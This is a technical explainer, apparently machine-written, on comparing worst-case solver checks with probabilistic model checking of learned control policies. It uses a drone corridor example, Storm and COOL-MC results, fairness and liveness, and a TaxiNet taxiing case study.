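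Gross and Spieker compared three analyses on simple games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. Avoidance is the grid with two moving obstacles. The last column gives the highest probability that any policy could produce, regardless of the trained policy.

| Game and event | Most likely action only | Random policy | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
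| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collides in fewer than 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

In Crazy Climber, the policy never collides if it always takes the most likely action, but it collides with probability 1 if it samples its actions. The property has no time horizon, so this may happen for the same reason as the drone's certain crash, where a small risk at every step accumulates to a probability of 1. The table does not show how soon the collision comes. It does show that a safety proof for the most likely actions does not carry over to a policy that samples its actions.

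The random policies reached every state of the MDP in all three games, so building the chain state by state did not reduce the number of states. Nearly all of the time went into building the chain, which requires the tool to query the network in each state. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses the same weighted sum for policies that run on noisy quantum computers.

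COOL-MC can also leave some of the policy's choices open. If a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action that the policy would take at any of these levels. The result is an MDP again, and Storm computes the lowest and highest probabilities over the open choices.

### What limits the method

The state space must be finite and, in practice, fit into memory. Continuous quantities such as speed need rounding or abstraction. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem known as *state explosion*. With only ten possible values for each of Aurora's 30 inputs, there would be up to 10³⁰ states. Policies with memory make this worse because COOL-MC supports only memoryless policies, so the user must add any relevant history to the state.

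Storm can shrink a model by merging states that behave alike, which removed 95% of the states of the board game in the tutorial by Volk and colleagues. It can also store a model as a compact graph called a decision diagram, which represents the game's 44,954 transitions with 946 nodes. Both methods depend on regularities in the model, which a neural policy may destroy by treating similar states differently.

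The method also requires a probability for every outcome, which may be inaccurate. The probabilities in the sepsis model come from hospital treatment between 2001 and 2012, and medical practice has changed since. In *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-bridge Network Maintenance* (Gross, 2026), a policy divides a repair budget among three bridges. It violates the safety requirement with probability 3.5% over 20 years, while the best possible policy would never violate it. Gross made up the rates at which the bridges deteriorate, so the comparison with the best policy is informative within the model, but the 3.5% is not an estimate for any real bridge. Storm also accepts interval MDPs, which replace exact probabilities with ranges.

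Finally, the results contain numerical errors. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes two causes. Computers usually store numbers such as 0.1 with a tiny rounding error, and these errors can accumulate. The more serious cause concerns properties without a horizon. The standard method, *value iteration*, repeats the recursion until the values hardly change, but they may still be far from the true values.

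Suppose a program checking the corridor stops as soon as no value changes by more than 0.001. It would stop after the fourth round and report a = 0.000475 as the probability of ever crashing, when the true value is 1. Storm would avoid this mistake because it first searches the graph for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, but stopping too early can also give wrong answers for probabilities between 0 and 1.

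A remedy is *interval iteration*, which approaches the true value from below and from above and stops when the two bounds are close enough. Storm offers this and similar methods, which are slightly slower. It can also calculate with exact fractions, but this is much slower for large models. Its default precision is 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened this to 0.1, the calculated best chance of winning their board game was 0.58 instead of 0.63. For most policies an error in the sixth decimal place is harmless, but it matters if the requirement is at most one failure in ten million.

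### Sampling runs instead

A chain that is too large to build can still be simulated. *Statistical model checking* generates many random runs, checks the property on each one, and estimates the probability of failure from the share of runs that fail. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, applied this to neural policies. The network picks the action in each state, and the MDP supplies the random outcome. They implemented the method in the Modest Toolset, another collection of verification programs, and used it to measure how risky a policy is and whether further training improves it. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), the network can remain a black box, but the method still needs an executable formal model.

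The number of runs depends on the desired accuracy. Let ε be the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, it is enough to simulate

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. To estimate the drone's crash probability over 100 steps to within 0.005 with 95% confidence, set ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05. This gives n = 73,778 flights. The true value is about 0.023, so the estimate will probably lie between 0.018 and 0.028. "95% confidence" means that if many people repeated the whole experiment, at most 5% of them would get an estimate that is off by more than 0.005.

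The formula doesn't contain the number of states, so a model with 10³⁰ states needs no more runs than the corridor, although each run may take longer. The same approach works for rewards. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) uses it to compare the average reward of a neural policy with that of the expert policy it imitates.

Sampling requires many runs when failures are rare. Over ten steps the drone crashes with probability 0.00189, so an error of 0.005 would be larger than the probability itself. For an error of 0.0002, the formula gives 46 million flights. It overestimates the number needed when probabilities are small, and sharper formulas give far lower numbers, but rare failures still require many runs. If someone simulates 1,000 flights of three steps each, there is a 78% chance that none of them crashes. Even 3,000 flights without a crash would only support the claim, with 95%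 confidence, that the probability is below about 0.001, four times the true value.

Sampling also requires a probability for everything that can vary. If the model assigns no probabilities to the gust, as in the worst-case model, the simulation has no distribution to draw it from and cannot run.

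## How do the two guarantees relate?

For the drone, the query is UNSAT at exactly those horizons where the crash probability is 0. In a finite model, the two methods agree in this way if T permits exactly the transitions that have positive probability. This agreement may not hold in continuous models or for liveness properties.

### From UNSAT to probability zero

Suppose T contains the support, meaning that T(x, x') is true whenever P(x' | x, π(x)) > 0. Suppose also that the solver returns UNSAT for a horizon of k steps. Then:

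1. Each step of a random run follows T with probability 1.
2. A run has only k steps up to the horizon, so with probability 1 all of them follow T.
3. UNSAT means that no run of at most k such steps leads from an initial state to a bad state.
4. The probability of reaching a bad state within k steps is therefore 0.

This argument uses neither probability values nor independence, so it holds for every distribution whose support lies inside T. The distribution of the gusts can depend on the whole flight so far or on the policy's next action.

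But the assumption about T can easily fail. A normal distribution, the most common model of noise, gives positive probability to arbitrarily large values, so no bounded set of gusts contains its support. If the policy samples its actions, T must also allow every action the policy might draw.

### From SAT to a positive probability

A SAT answer comes with a run x₁, …, xₖ that ends in a bad state. In a finite Markov chain where T matches the support exactly, every transition in this run has positive probability, and so does their product:

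P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₂) · … · P(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) > 0

The failure probability from x₁ is at least this product, because every longer run that begins this way also fails. Katoen (2018) uses this argument in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* to prove that the probability of reaching a state is positive if and only if some run reaches it. A system therefore stays safe with probability 1 if and only if all its runs are safe.

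Another way to see the connection is to compare two recursions. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, analyse learned policies in models without probabilities. They give a failure state the value 1, and any other state the highest value among its possible successors. With a horizon added, the rule for states that are not bad is

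Vₖ₊₁(x) = max Vₖ(x'), where the maximum runs over all x' with T(x, x')

starting from V₀(x) = 0. This is the recursion for the failure probability pₖ(x), with a maximum in place of the weighted average. An average with positive weights is above zero exactly when at least one of its terms is, so Vₖ(x) = 1 exactly when pₖ(x) > 0.

The product along the run is a valid lower bound on the true failure probability, but it may be far below it. For a three-step flight, the product is 0.05³ = 0.000125, half the true value, because the mirror-image run contributes the other half. For 100 steps, the crash probability is about 0.023. The solver might return a run that begins with three gusts in the same direction, which again gives 0.000125, or it might equally return 97 calm steps followed by three gusts, which gives about 0.000000005.

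*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that queries about a single decision have the same limitation. An algorithm in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) therefore measures the unsafe share of the input region. It keeps halving the region until each piece is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe pieces. The resulting *violation rate* is the probability of a violation if all inputs in the region are equally likely, but the states a running policy encounters may not be equally likely.

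If T permits transitions that the environment can't make, a SAT answer doesn't even show that the failure probability is positive, because the run may contain one of them.

Correlation between gusts can cause the same problem. Suppose gusts always alternate in direction, with any number of calm steps in between. The drone then never gets further than 2 from the centre and cannot crash. But T still permits a gust in either direction at every position, so the three-step query remains SAT. An UNSAT answer would have held for this wind too. The lower bound from a SAT answer, however, requires a Markov chain, and here the chain's state would have to include the direction of the last gust.

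### Violating runs with probability zero

Now let positions and gusts be real numbers, with each gust drawn independently and uniformly from [−2, 2]. Any exact gust value then has probability zero, and so does every individual flight, safe or not. The product of transition probabilities therefore no longer gives a useful bound.

At three steps the query is still SAT, because three gusts of exactly 2 take the drone to 2, 3 and 4. But if any of them is even slightly weaker, the drone stops short of the wall, so the crash probability is 0. With a fourth step, the drone reaches the wall if its four gusts fall short of 2 by no more than 1 in total. The probability of this is (1/24) / 4⁴ = 1/6,144, where 1/24 is the volume of the set of permitted shortfalls and 4⁴ is the volume of all possible gust sequences. Counting both walls, the crash probability is 1/3,072, or about 0.0003.

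The general principle is that a violating run implies a positive probability if all sufficiently similar runs also fail. For independent disturbances, three conditions are enough:

- Values close to each disturbance in the run have positive probability. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, assume this for the whole disturbance set: every ball around every possible disturbance, however small, has positive probability.
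- Near the run, small changes in the state or the disturbance cause only small changes in the next state.
- The run ends inside the bad set and not on its edge.

The second condition may fail when a policy chooses among a few discrete actions. A ReLU network's scores vary continuously with its input, but the highest-scoring action can change abruptly. If the violating run passes exactly through a point where this happens, the policy may choose a different action in similar runs and keep them safe.

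A second query can test the third condition. For the drone, the engineer would change the crash distance from 4 to 4.01. The query then becomes UNSAT at three steps but stays SAT at four.

### Without a time limit

In a finite Markov chain where every state has some path to a bad state, the chain eventually reaches a bad state with probability 1. To prove this, choose n so that every state has such a path of at most n steps, and let q be the smallest probability among these paths. Whatever the chain has done so far, it reaches a bad state within the next n steps with probability at least q. The probability that it avoids bad states for m blocks of n steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵐ, which tends to 0 as m grows.

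For the original drone, with its whole-number positions, n = 3 and q is at least 0.05³, because three gusts toward the nearer wall always cause a crash. So without a time limit the drone is unsafe by either standard. The two standards can give different results only over a finite horizon, where a probabilistic requirement may allow a small chance of a crash that a worst-case proof would have to rule out.

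The result changes if the system can reach permanent safety. Suppose the flight has a 1% chance of ending safely before each step. The probability that the drone eventually crashes is then only about 0.022, although the unbounded query is still SAT. In general, a finite Markov chain eventually enters, with probability 1, a *bottom strongly connected component*, a group of states that can all reach one another and that the chain cannot leave. It then visits every state in the group infinitely often. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, call this a fundamental property of Markov chains. Here the two crash positions and the safe ending each form a group of one state.

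A similar rule holds for continuous systems. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, showed that infinite-horizon results depend on *absorbing sets*, which are sets that the process, once inside, stays in with probability 1. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) gives a stronger result for models in which a policy chooses the actions. If no policy can keep the process inside any subset of the safe region with probability 1, the process eventually leaves the region with probability 1 under every policy. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) lists computing absorbing sets for continuous systems as an open problem.

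Wu and colleagues connect this to worst-case analysis. A *robust invariant set* is a set that the system cannot leave, whatever values the disturbances take. They assume continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe region, and independent disturbances that satisfy the condition on small balls. Then some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set. Whether such a set exists depends only on the dynamics and the range of the disturbances, so determining this doesn't require knowing their distribution.

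For the drone with real-valued positions, a small change in the gust limit can change the probability of an eventual crash from 0 to 1. If gusts have a strength of at most 1, the drone never gets further than 1 from the centre, and the interval from −1 to 1 is a robust invariant set. If the limit is 1.01, strong gusts can push the drone outward by 0.01 per step, no robust invariant set exists, and the drone eventually crashes with probability 1. But a crash takes at least 300 steps, and the average time until one would be extremely long, so the difference has no practical importance for a drone with a limited flight time.

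### Properties that require something to happen

For liveness, a worst-case analysis can report a violation even though success has probability 1. Suppose a device keeps sending a message until it gets through, and each attempt fails with probability 0.5. The worst-case model has two states, "waiting" and "delivered", and T allows a move from "waiting" to either state, so the model contains a run that stays in "waiting" forever and violates liveness. The probability of n failures in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the device delivers the message with probability 1.

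In a finite chain, a safety violation has positive probability because it takes finitely many steps, but a liveness violation takes infinitely many, and their probabilities can multiply to zero. If the device has a deadline of 20 attempts, a violation is finite and has a probability of about one in a million, so a solver that finds the violating run is correct.

A worst-case guarantee implies a probabilistic one. If every run that T permits succeeds, success has probability 1 under any distribution over those runs. The proofs that Aurora always eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss establish a worst-case guarantee.

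For finite chains, Katoen gives a test that doesn't require knowing the probabilities. The system reaches its goal with probability 1 if and only if the goal is reachable from every state the system can enter before reaching it. The message example passes this test because the next attempt can always succeed, but it would fail if the device could also break down permanently. Hart, Sharir and Pnueli had found something similar for concurrent programs with finitely many states. Their conditions for termination with probability 1, given in *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, depend on which transitions are possible but not on how probable they are.

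In infinite chains, unlike finite ones, the probability values can affect whether an event has probability 1. Katoen shows this with a chain that models a queue with no maximum length, which at each step grows by one message with probability p and otherwise shrinks by one. The queue eventually empties with probability 1 if p is at most 1/2, but if p = 3/4, a queue that starts with one message empties with probability only 1/3. Both queues have the same transition relation T, so a method that uses only T cannot distinguish them.

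### Fairness

A worst-case analysis can exclude the endless series of failures by assuming *fairness*. In the version Katoen uses, a run is fair if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it also visits each of that state's possible successors infinitely often. The run that waits forever is unfair because it never visits "delivered". In a finite Markov chain, the fair runs together have probability 1, and the system reaches a goal with probability 1 if and only if every fair run reaches it.

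Fairness is an assumption about the environment, and it is false if someone has cut the cable, because every attempt then fails. It can also be false if the equipment wears out. Suppose that attempt n succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1)², so the first has a chance of 1/4 and the second 1/9. Each attempt could succeed, but the probability that none ever does is 1/2.

Researchers in *nondeterministic planning* look for policies in models that list each action's possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. A *strong solution* reaches the goal on every run, and a *strong cyclic solution* reaches it on every fair run. Resending a message until it arrives is a strong cyclic solution but not a strong one.

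In *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) warn that fairness and randomness are interchangeable only for simple goals. In their example, a system moves between three positions. From the left or right it always goes to the middle, and from the middle it may go either way. The goal is to be on the left and then on the left again two steps later. If the system chooses at random in the middle, this happens with probability 1. But a run that alternates forever between left and right never achieves the goal, even though it is fair because it takes every possible transition infinitely often. Aminof and colleagues found that planning algorithms in three published papers relied on a reduction that is correct for random outcomes but wrong for this kind of fairness.

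Fairness makes no difference to safety, because it restricts only what happens over infinitely many steps and a crash needs finitely many. Schmalz and Jain therefore treat the nondeterminism as an adversary. They also show how to turn a safety problem into a goal-reaching one by adding an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every step outside the failure states and making the failure states inescapable. A policy is then safe if and only if it reaches the goal on every fair run. The drone with a 1% chance of ending its flight is a probabilistic version of this construction. The drone fails the test because it ends safely with probability 0.978 rather than 1.

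A learned policy has a *fault* if one of its decisions may lead from a state where some policy could guarantee safety to a state where none can. In the original corridor, no policy can guarantee safety against repeated gusts of 2, so the drone's policy has no faults. An algorithm for finding such faults settled almost all of its test problems within a second, including some with up to 80 integer variables.

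### Open choices and random outcomes together

Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, combined the worst-case and probabilistic treatments in a single model. In some states chance determines the next state, and in others a *scheduler* chooses it, possibly using the whole history. Such a program is correct if it satisfies its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler. For a learned policy, the scheduler could represent another agent, while wind gusts remain random.

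Ten years later, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis determined how hard such problems are. For a finite program without a scheduler, their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the program and exponential in the length of the specification. With a scheduler, the time is quadratic in the size of the program and doubly exponential in the length of the specification. They proved that this double exponential is unavoidable in the worst case. Specifications tend to be short and programs large, which makes this growth less of a problem. They also note that the exact probabilities don't affect whether a finite program is correct with probability 1. The exact probabilities do matter when the requirement is a threshold such as 0.99.

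| Result | Justified claim | Unjustified claim |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT for k steps, and T contains the support | The failure probability within k steps is 0, even with correlated disturbances | The system is safe after step k or against outcomes outside T |
| SAT in a finite Markov chain, and T equals the support | The failure probability is at least the product along the run, which is positive | Failure is likely, or failure is rare |
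| SAT with continuous states or with a T larger than the support | The model permits a failure | The failure probability is positive (this needs a further check) |
| Every state of a finite chain can reach a bad state | The system eventually fails with probability 1 | The system will fail within its service life |
| Every run that T permits reaches the goal | Success has probability 1 for any distribution inside T | The system succeeds even if outcomes outside T occur |
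| Some run that T permits never reaches the goal | Success is not guaranteed on every run | The probability of success is below 1 |
| Every fair run of a finite chain reaches the goal | Success has probability 1, whatever the positive transition probabilities are | The system succeeds by a given deadline |

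## When is worst-case treatment too conservative to be useful?

A worst-case check rejects a policy if any permitted run ends badly, even if that run is extremely unlikely. The check is then *conservative*, meaning that it is sound but rejects policies that are acceptable in practice. Some conservatism is reasonable in exchange for a proof that needs no probabilities. The check stops being useful when good and bad policies both fail it, because the result then depends only on the model of the environment. Unbounded noise makes every policy fail. Rare faults and small disturbances that add up can have the same effect, depending on the horizon and on how strongly the policy corrects deviations.

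### Noise without a limit

Suppose positions in the corridor are real numbers and the gusts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gust must be at least 4, or eight standard deviations, to crash the drone from the centre line in one step, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. But a normal distribution has unbounded support, so T must permit every next position from every position. The query is therefore SAT at a horizon of one step for every policy, so the result cannot distinguish a good policy from one that steers straight at the wall.

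Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) point out in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* that if the noise is unbounded, any bounded set of states is unsafe under a worst-case analysis. Real gusts have a limit, but nobody knows exactly what it is, and the normal distribution, used for convenience, may fit ordinary gusts well but extreme ones badly. Before using a solver, someone has to cut the distribution off at some value and account separately for values beyond it.

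### Rare faults

Now suppose mild gusts shift the drone by −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and positions are whole numbers again. If the motors work, the drone stays within 1 of the centre line, so it is safe on flights of any length. But suppose that at each step the motors ignore the policy's command with probability 0.001. A worst-case model includes the possibility that the motors ignore a command but not its probability, so the solver has to consider flights where they do so at every step. On such a flight, four gusts in the same direction crash the drone.

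In the probabilistic model, the drone crashes within four steps only if a gust pushes it off the centre line and then, in each of the next three steps, a fault coincides with another gust in the same direction. Counting both walls, the probability is 2 × 0.05 × (0.001 × 0.05)³, or about 10⁻¹⁴. The worst-case verdict is correct, but it depends on the controller failing three steps in a row, as if the drone had no working controller.

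A solver can handle such faults better if the query limits their number. Let fᵢ be 1 if the motors fail at step i and 0 otherwise. The limit is then a constraint such as f₁ + … + fₖ ≤ 2. With this constraint, the drone gets no further than 3, and the query is UNSAT at every horizon. The result assumes that the motors fail at most twice, which is a very safe assumption for a flight of ten steps. For a flight of 1,000 steps, the chance of three or more faults is about 8%, so the engineer would have to allow more of them.

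### Disturbances that add up

Even without faults or extreme values, an adversary can do something chance rarely does, which is to push in the same direction every time. The simplest model of this is a deviation x that starts at 0 and follows

x' = L·x + w

The disturbance w at each step is between −1 and 1, has mean zero, and is independent of earlier disturbances. L is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step of the closed loop. If L = 0.9, the policy removes a tenth of the deviation at each step. If L = 1, nothing corrects it, as when a robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns and every small error stays in the total.

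After T steps, the deviation is

x_T = w_T + L·w_{T−1} + … + L^{T−1}·w₁

The adversary sets every w to 1, which gives 1 + L + … + L^{T−1}. This sum equals T when L = 1. When L is below 1, it approaches 1/(1 − L) from below as T grows.

The corresponding limit for random disturbances takes a few more steps:

1. For any w that averages zero and lies between −1 and 1, the mean of exp(λw) is at most exp(λ²/2), whatever the number λ. This is Hoeffding's lemma.
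2. The disturbances are independent, so the means multiply, and the mean of exp(λx_T) is at most exp(λ²V/2), where V = 1 + L² + … + L^{2(T−1)}.
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that x_T reaches r is at most exp(λ²V/2 − λr). The best choice, λ = r/V, makes this exp(−r²/(2V)).
4. The same holds for −r. The two together have a probability of at most 2·exp(−r²/(2V)), which equals δ if r = √(2V·ln(2/δ)).

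For L = 1, V equals T, so the deviation stays within √(2T·ln(2/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound holds throughout the run, not just at its end, because Doob's inequality, which limits the highest value a fair random process reaches, can replace Markov's in step 3 without changing the result.

The table compares the two for δ = 0.001. The rows for L = 1 cover the whole run, and the others apply at any one time in a long run.

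| L | Steps | Worst case | Bound for random disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 39 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 390 |
| 0.99 | long run | 100 | 27.6 |
| 0.9 | long run | 10 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | long run | 2 | 4.5 |

Over 100 steps at L = 1, a system with 50 units of room on either side fails the worst-case check, although the chance that it uses up that room at any point is below 0.00001.

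Over ten steps, the worst case gives the tighter bound. This is partly because the probabilistic formula has to cover every distribution between −1 and 1, but no formula could do much better. If a separate coin toss sets each w to 1 or −1, all ten are the same with probability 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A limit that holds with probability 0.999 therefore can't be lower than 10.

For L = 0.9 the two bounds are close, and which is smaller depends on how many moments the probabilistic bound must cover. The bound of 8.9 applies to a single moment. A simple way to cover 100 moments is to divide δ by 100, known as a union bound, which raises the figure to 11.3, above the worst case of 10. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025) note in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* that a union bound can itself be conservative for long runs.

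For any L other than 1, the ratio of the worst case to the single-moment bound settles down in the long run, at √((1 + L)/|1 − L|) divided by √(2·ln(2/δ)). It is large only if L is close to 1, and only at L = 1 does it grow without limit. For δ = 0.001 the worst case is the tighter of the two whenever L is below about 0.88. (If L is above 1, both deviations grow exponentially, so their difference grows too, but such a system is in trouble under either treatment.)

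Liu and colleagues reach a less favourable result for worst-case analysis. In their comparison, which covers nonlinear systems where L limits how fast two runs can move apart, the worst-case bound is always looser than the probabilistic one. But their noise may have no hard limit, so they first choose a limit that the noise stays within with high probability, and that limit is already wide. When a hard limit on w is known, as it is here, either bound can be the tighter one.

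Worst-case analysis therefore suits short horizons and closed loops that contract (L clearly below 1). L depends partly on the policy because it describes the closed loop. If a worst-case check fails because deviations add up, training the policy to correct them more strongly may be better than changing the method of analysis.

Some tools add conservatism through approximation. For each time step, they compute a set that contains every state the system could have reached, rather than searching for one bad run. These sets are usually somewhat too large, and each is computed from the one before. Marzari and colleagues describe a leading method of this kind, in which the excess grows with the horizon unless the tool splits the sets into smaller pieces, which takes time. When verification fails because of this excess, an exact worst-case analysis of the same system might succeed.

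### An aircraft that steers by camera

Researchers have analysed one realistic system with both worst-case and probabilistic models. Boeing is developing this experimental system to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to the line. A simple controller then goes straight, turns left or turns right. Together, the network and controller act as the policy. The aircraft must always stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

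No solver query could include this network, the camera and every possible view of a taxiway, so both studies leave them out and model only the errors in the estimates. They also divide distance and heading into a few bands.

The worst-case study is *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). In its model, the network may return any estimate at any time. The aircraft is safe if all estimates are correct, so the controller itself is sound, but two wrong estimates can cause a violation. For example, if the aircraft is heading straight and the network estimates that it is heading left, the controller turns it right. If the network returns the same estimate again, the controller turns the aircraft further right, and the heading exceeds 35 degrees.

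Păsăreanu and colleagues then computed the *weakest assumption*, a state machine that accepts exactly those sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. With three bands for distance and three for heading, the controller and aircraft have 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 bands for distance, the numbers are 92,709 and 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The assumption also yields requirements for single estimates. For example, if the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading right, the estimate must be one of three that make the controller turn left, but it doesn't have to be correct. Boeing uses these conditions to help work out what the network must be able to do, so the worst-case analysis was still useful even though no network could pass it unconditionally.

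The probabilistic study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images for which the true position was known. In the 7,035 images where the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet reported a straight heading 67.5% of the time, a left heading 30.4% and a right heading 2.1%. The study used these shares as transition probabilities in a Markov chain with five bands for distance. PRISM analysed 30 steps of one version of the chain in less than 0.1 seconds.

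Păsăreanu and colleagues present the resulting probabilities as curves, but they also print the whole model, from which the numbers are easy to calculate. An aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight breaks one of the two rules with a probability of about 1% within two decisions, 17% within ten and 48% within 30. The two successive wrong estimates in the worst-case counterexample are therefore an ordinary event for this network, and the system as it stands fails under both the worst-case and the probabilistic treatment.

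But the percentages depend heavily on the model. The worst-case study also includes a PRISM model, with error rates from the same number of images but only three bands for distance. This model gives 8% within two decisions, 49% within ten and 88% within 30. The taxiway is equally wide in both models, but a wrong turn moves the aircraft across a third of the width in this one and a fifth in the other. Neither set of figures is an estimate for a real aircraft. The counterexample with two wrong headings exists in both models, although it too relies on their crude steering, in which a single command changes the heading by a whole band.

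A follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the choice of images matters. It divides Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The paper then analyses runs of 40 steps, 20 in each kind of light. It assumes that the aircraft starts on the line and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and takes the worst case over all starting distributions that meet this condition.

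| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure describes an aircraft for which the light changes at random from one step to the next. It is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. (Over 40 steps, the earlier five-band model gives about 58%. It treats errors in distance and heading as independent, while Watson and colleagues measured them jointly, which may explain much of the difference.)

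Watson and colleagues also treat the light as a worst case while leaving the estimates random. For a suitable set of starting conditions, they prove that the probability of an error over k periods of 20 steps, bright or dark in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ. This bound is 52% for two periods and 97% for ten. Conservatism accumulates here too, because the bound applies the worst single-period risk to every period, and they warn that it is not tight.

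### Shields that block too much

A *shield* is a program that checks each action of a policy, during or after training, and blocks dangerous ones before they take effect. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), the usual shields are deterministic, meaning that they classify each action in a given state as either safe or unsafe. If "safe" means that no sequence of outcomes can lead to a failure, a shield has all the problems above. They are especially easy to see here, because a shield that is too strict leaves the policy no action to take.

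The original corridor, with gusts of 2, is an example, because the shield ends up blocking every action at every position. At position 3, every action can lead to a crash in the next step, so the shield blocks all three. It must then keep the drone away from position 3, and therefore away from position 2, where a gust could carry it to 3 whatever the drone does. But a gust can carry the drone to 2 or −2 even from the centre line, so no action there is safe either.

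*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) addresses this difficulty with shields that use probabilistic model checking to compute how likely each action is to lead to a failure, and block the actions that are too risky. This allows a trade-off between safety and the progress the learner needs to make. At position 3 in the corridor, the probability of a crash within ten steps is 0.054 if the drone moves toward the centre, 0.098 if it stays, and 0.95 if it moves toward the wall, assuming that it follows its usual policy afterwards. A probabilistic shield can allow the move toward the centre, which is clearly the best option even though none of the three is safe.

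For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues turned their assumption into a guard that monitors the estimates and stops the system before a violation. They used PRISM to confirm that the guarded aircraft never breaks either rule. The probability that the guard has stopped the system approaches 1 as the horizon grows, but it does so more slowly when the network is more accurate.

This guard is not too strict, though. In the model, the aircraft starts at a known place and always responds to commands in the same way, so the estimates so far determine exactly where it is. The guard stops it only if the next command would break a rule. The figures of 8%, 49% and 88% for the three-band model are therefore also the probabilities that the guard stops the aircraft within two, ten and 30 estimates. Frequent interventions can be a sign that a shield is too conservative, but here they happen because the network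 makes too many mistakes.

### What the conservatism pays for

A worst-case proof needs no distribution, and for many systems nobody has a trustworthy one. The probabilistic analysis of TaxiNet assumes that the images in operation come from the same fixed distribution as the 11,108 test images. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and call relaxing it a challenging task for future research. Testing only in bright light would have given an error probability of 3%, but in the dark the probability in the same model would have been 18 times as high. The weakest assumption is equally valid in both conditions, though the network will satisfy it less often in the dark.

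A worst-case proof also does not need to assume independence. In the probabilistic study, a second guard checks whether the network is likely to be wrong about an image. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. In the data, 17.9% of images failed, so if failures are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But ten images taken in quick succession show the same taxiway in the same light, and fog that spoils one will probably spoil the rest. A worst-case model allows any pattern of failures, including runs like this.

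An attacker can deliberately cause errors that rarely occur by chance. Someone who can tamper with the camera's view would produce the two wrong headings that turn the aircraft too far, and someone who can add a small error to a robot's position at every step would add it in the same direction each time. In such cases, the solver's counterexample is a realistic plan of attack, however improbable it is under random errors.

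The measured error rates may also make the system look safer than it is. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give two reasons. The rates come from a limited number of images, and the true rate can vary between positions that the model puts in the same band. A probabilistic analysis that ignores these problems may approve an unsafe system. For camera-based systems, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, criticise both the worst-case assumption of bounded errors and the probabilistic assumption of a single known distribution as too rigid for new environments.

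### How to recognise useless conservatism

A failed check doesn't come with a label that says whether to blame the policy or the analysis. Several signs point to the analysis:

- The counterexample needs an extreme disturbance at every step. To test this, an engineer can limit how many of the disturbances may be extreme, or limit their sum, and run the query again. If the answer changes to UNSAT under a limit that operation would hardly ever exceed, the original verdict depended on a conspiracy of events.
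- No policy passes. If the check also rejects a simple, trusted controller, or if every action from the starting state can lead to a failure, the result describes the environment and contains no information about the policy.
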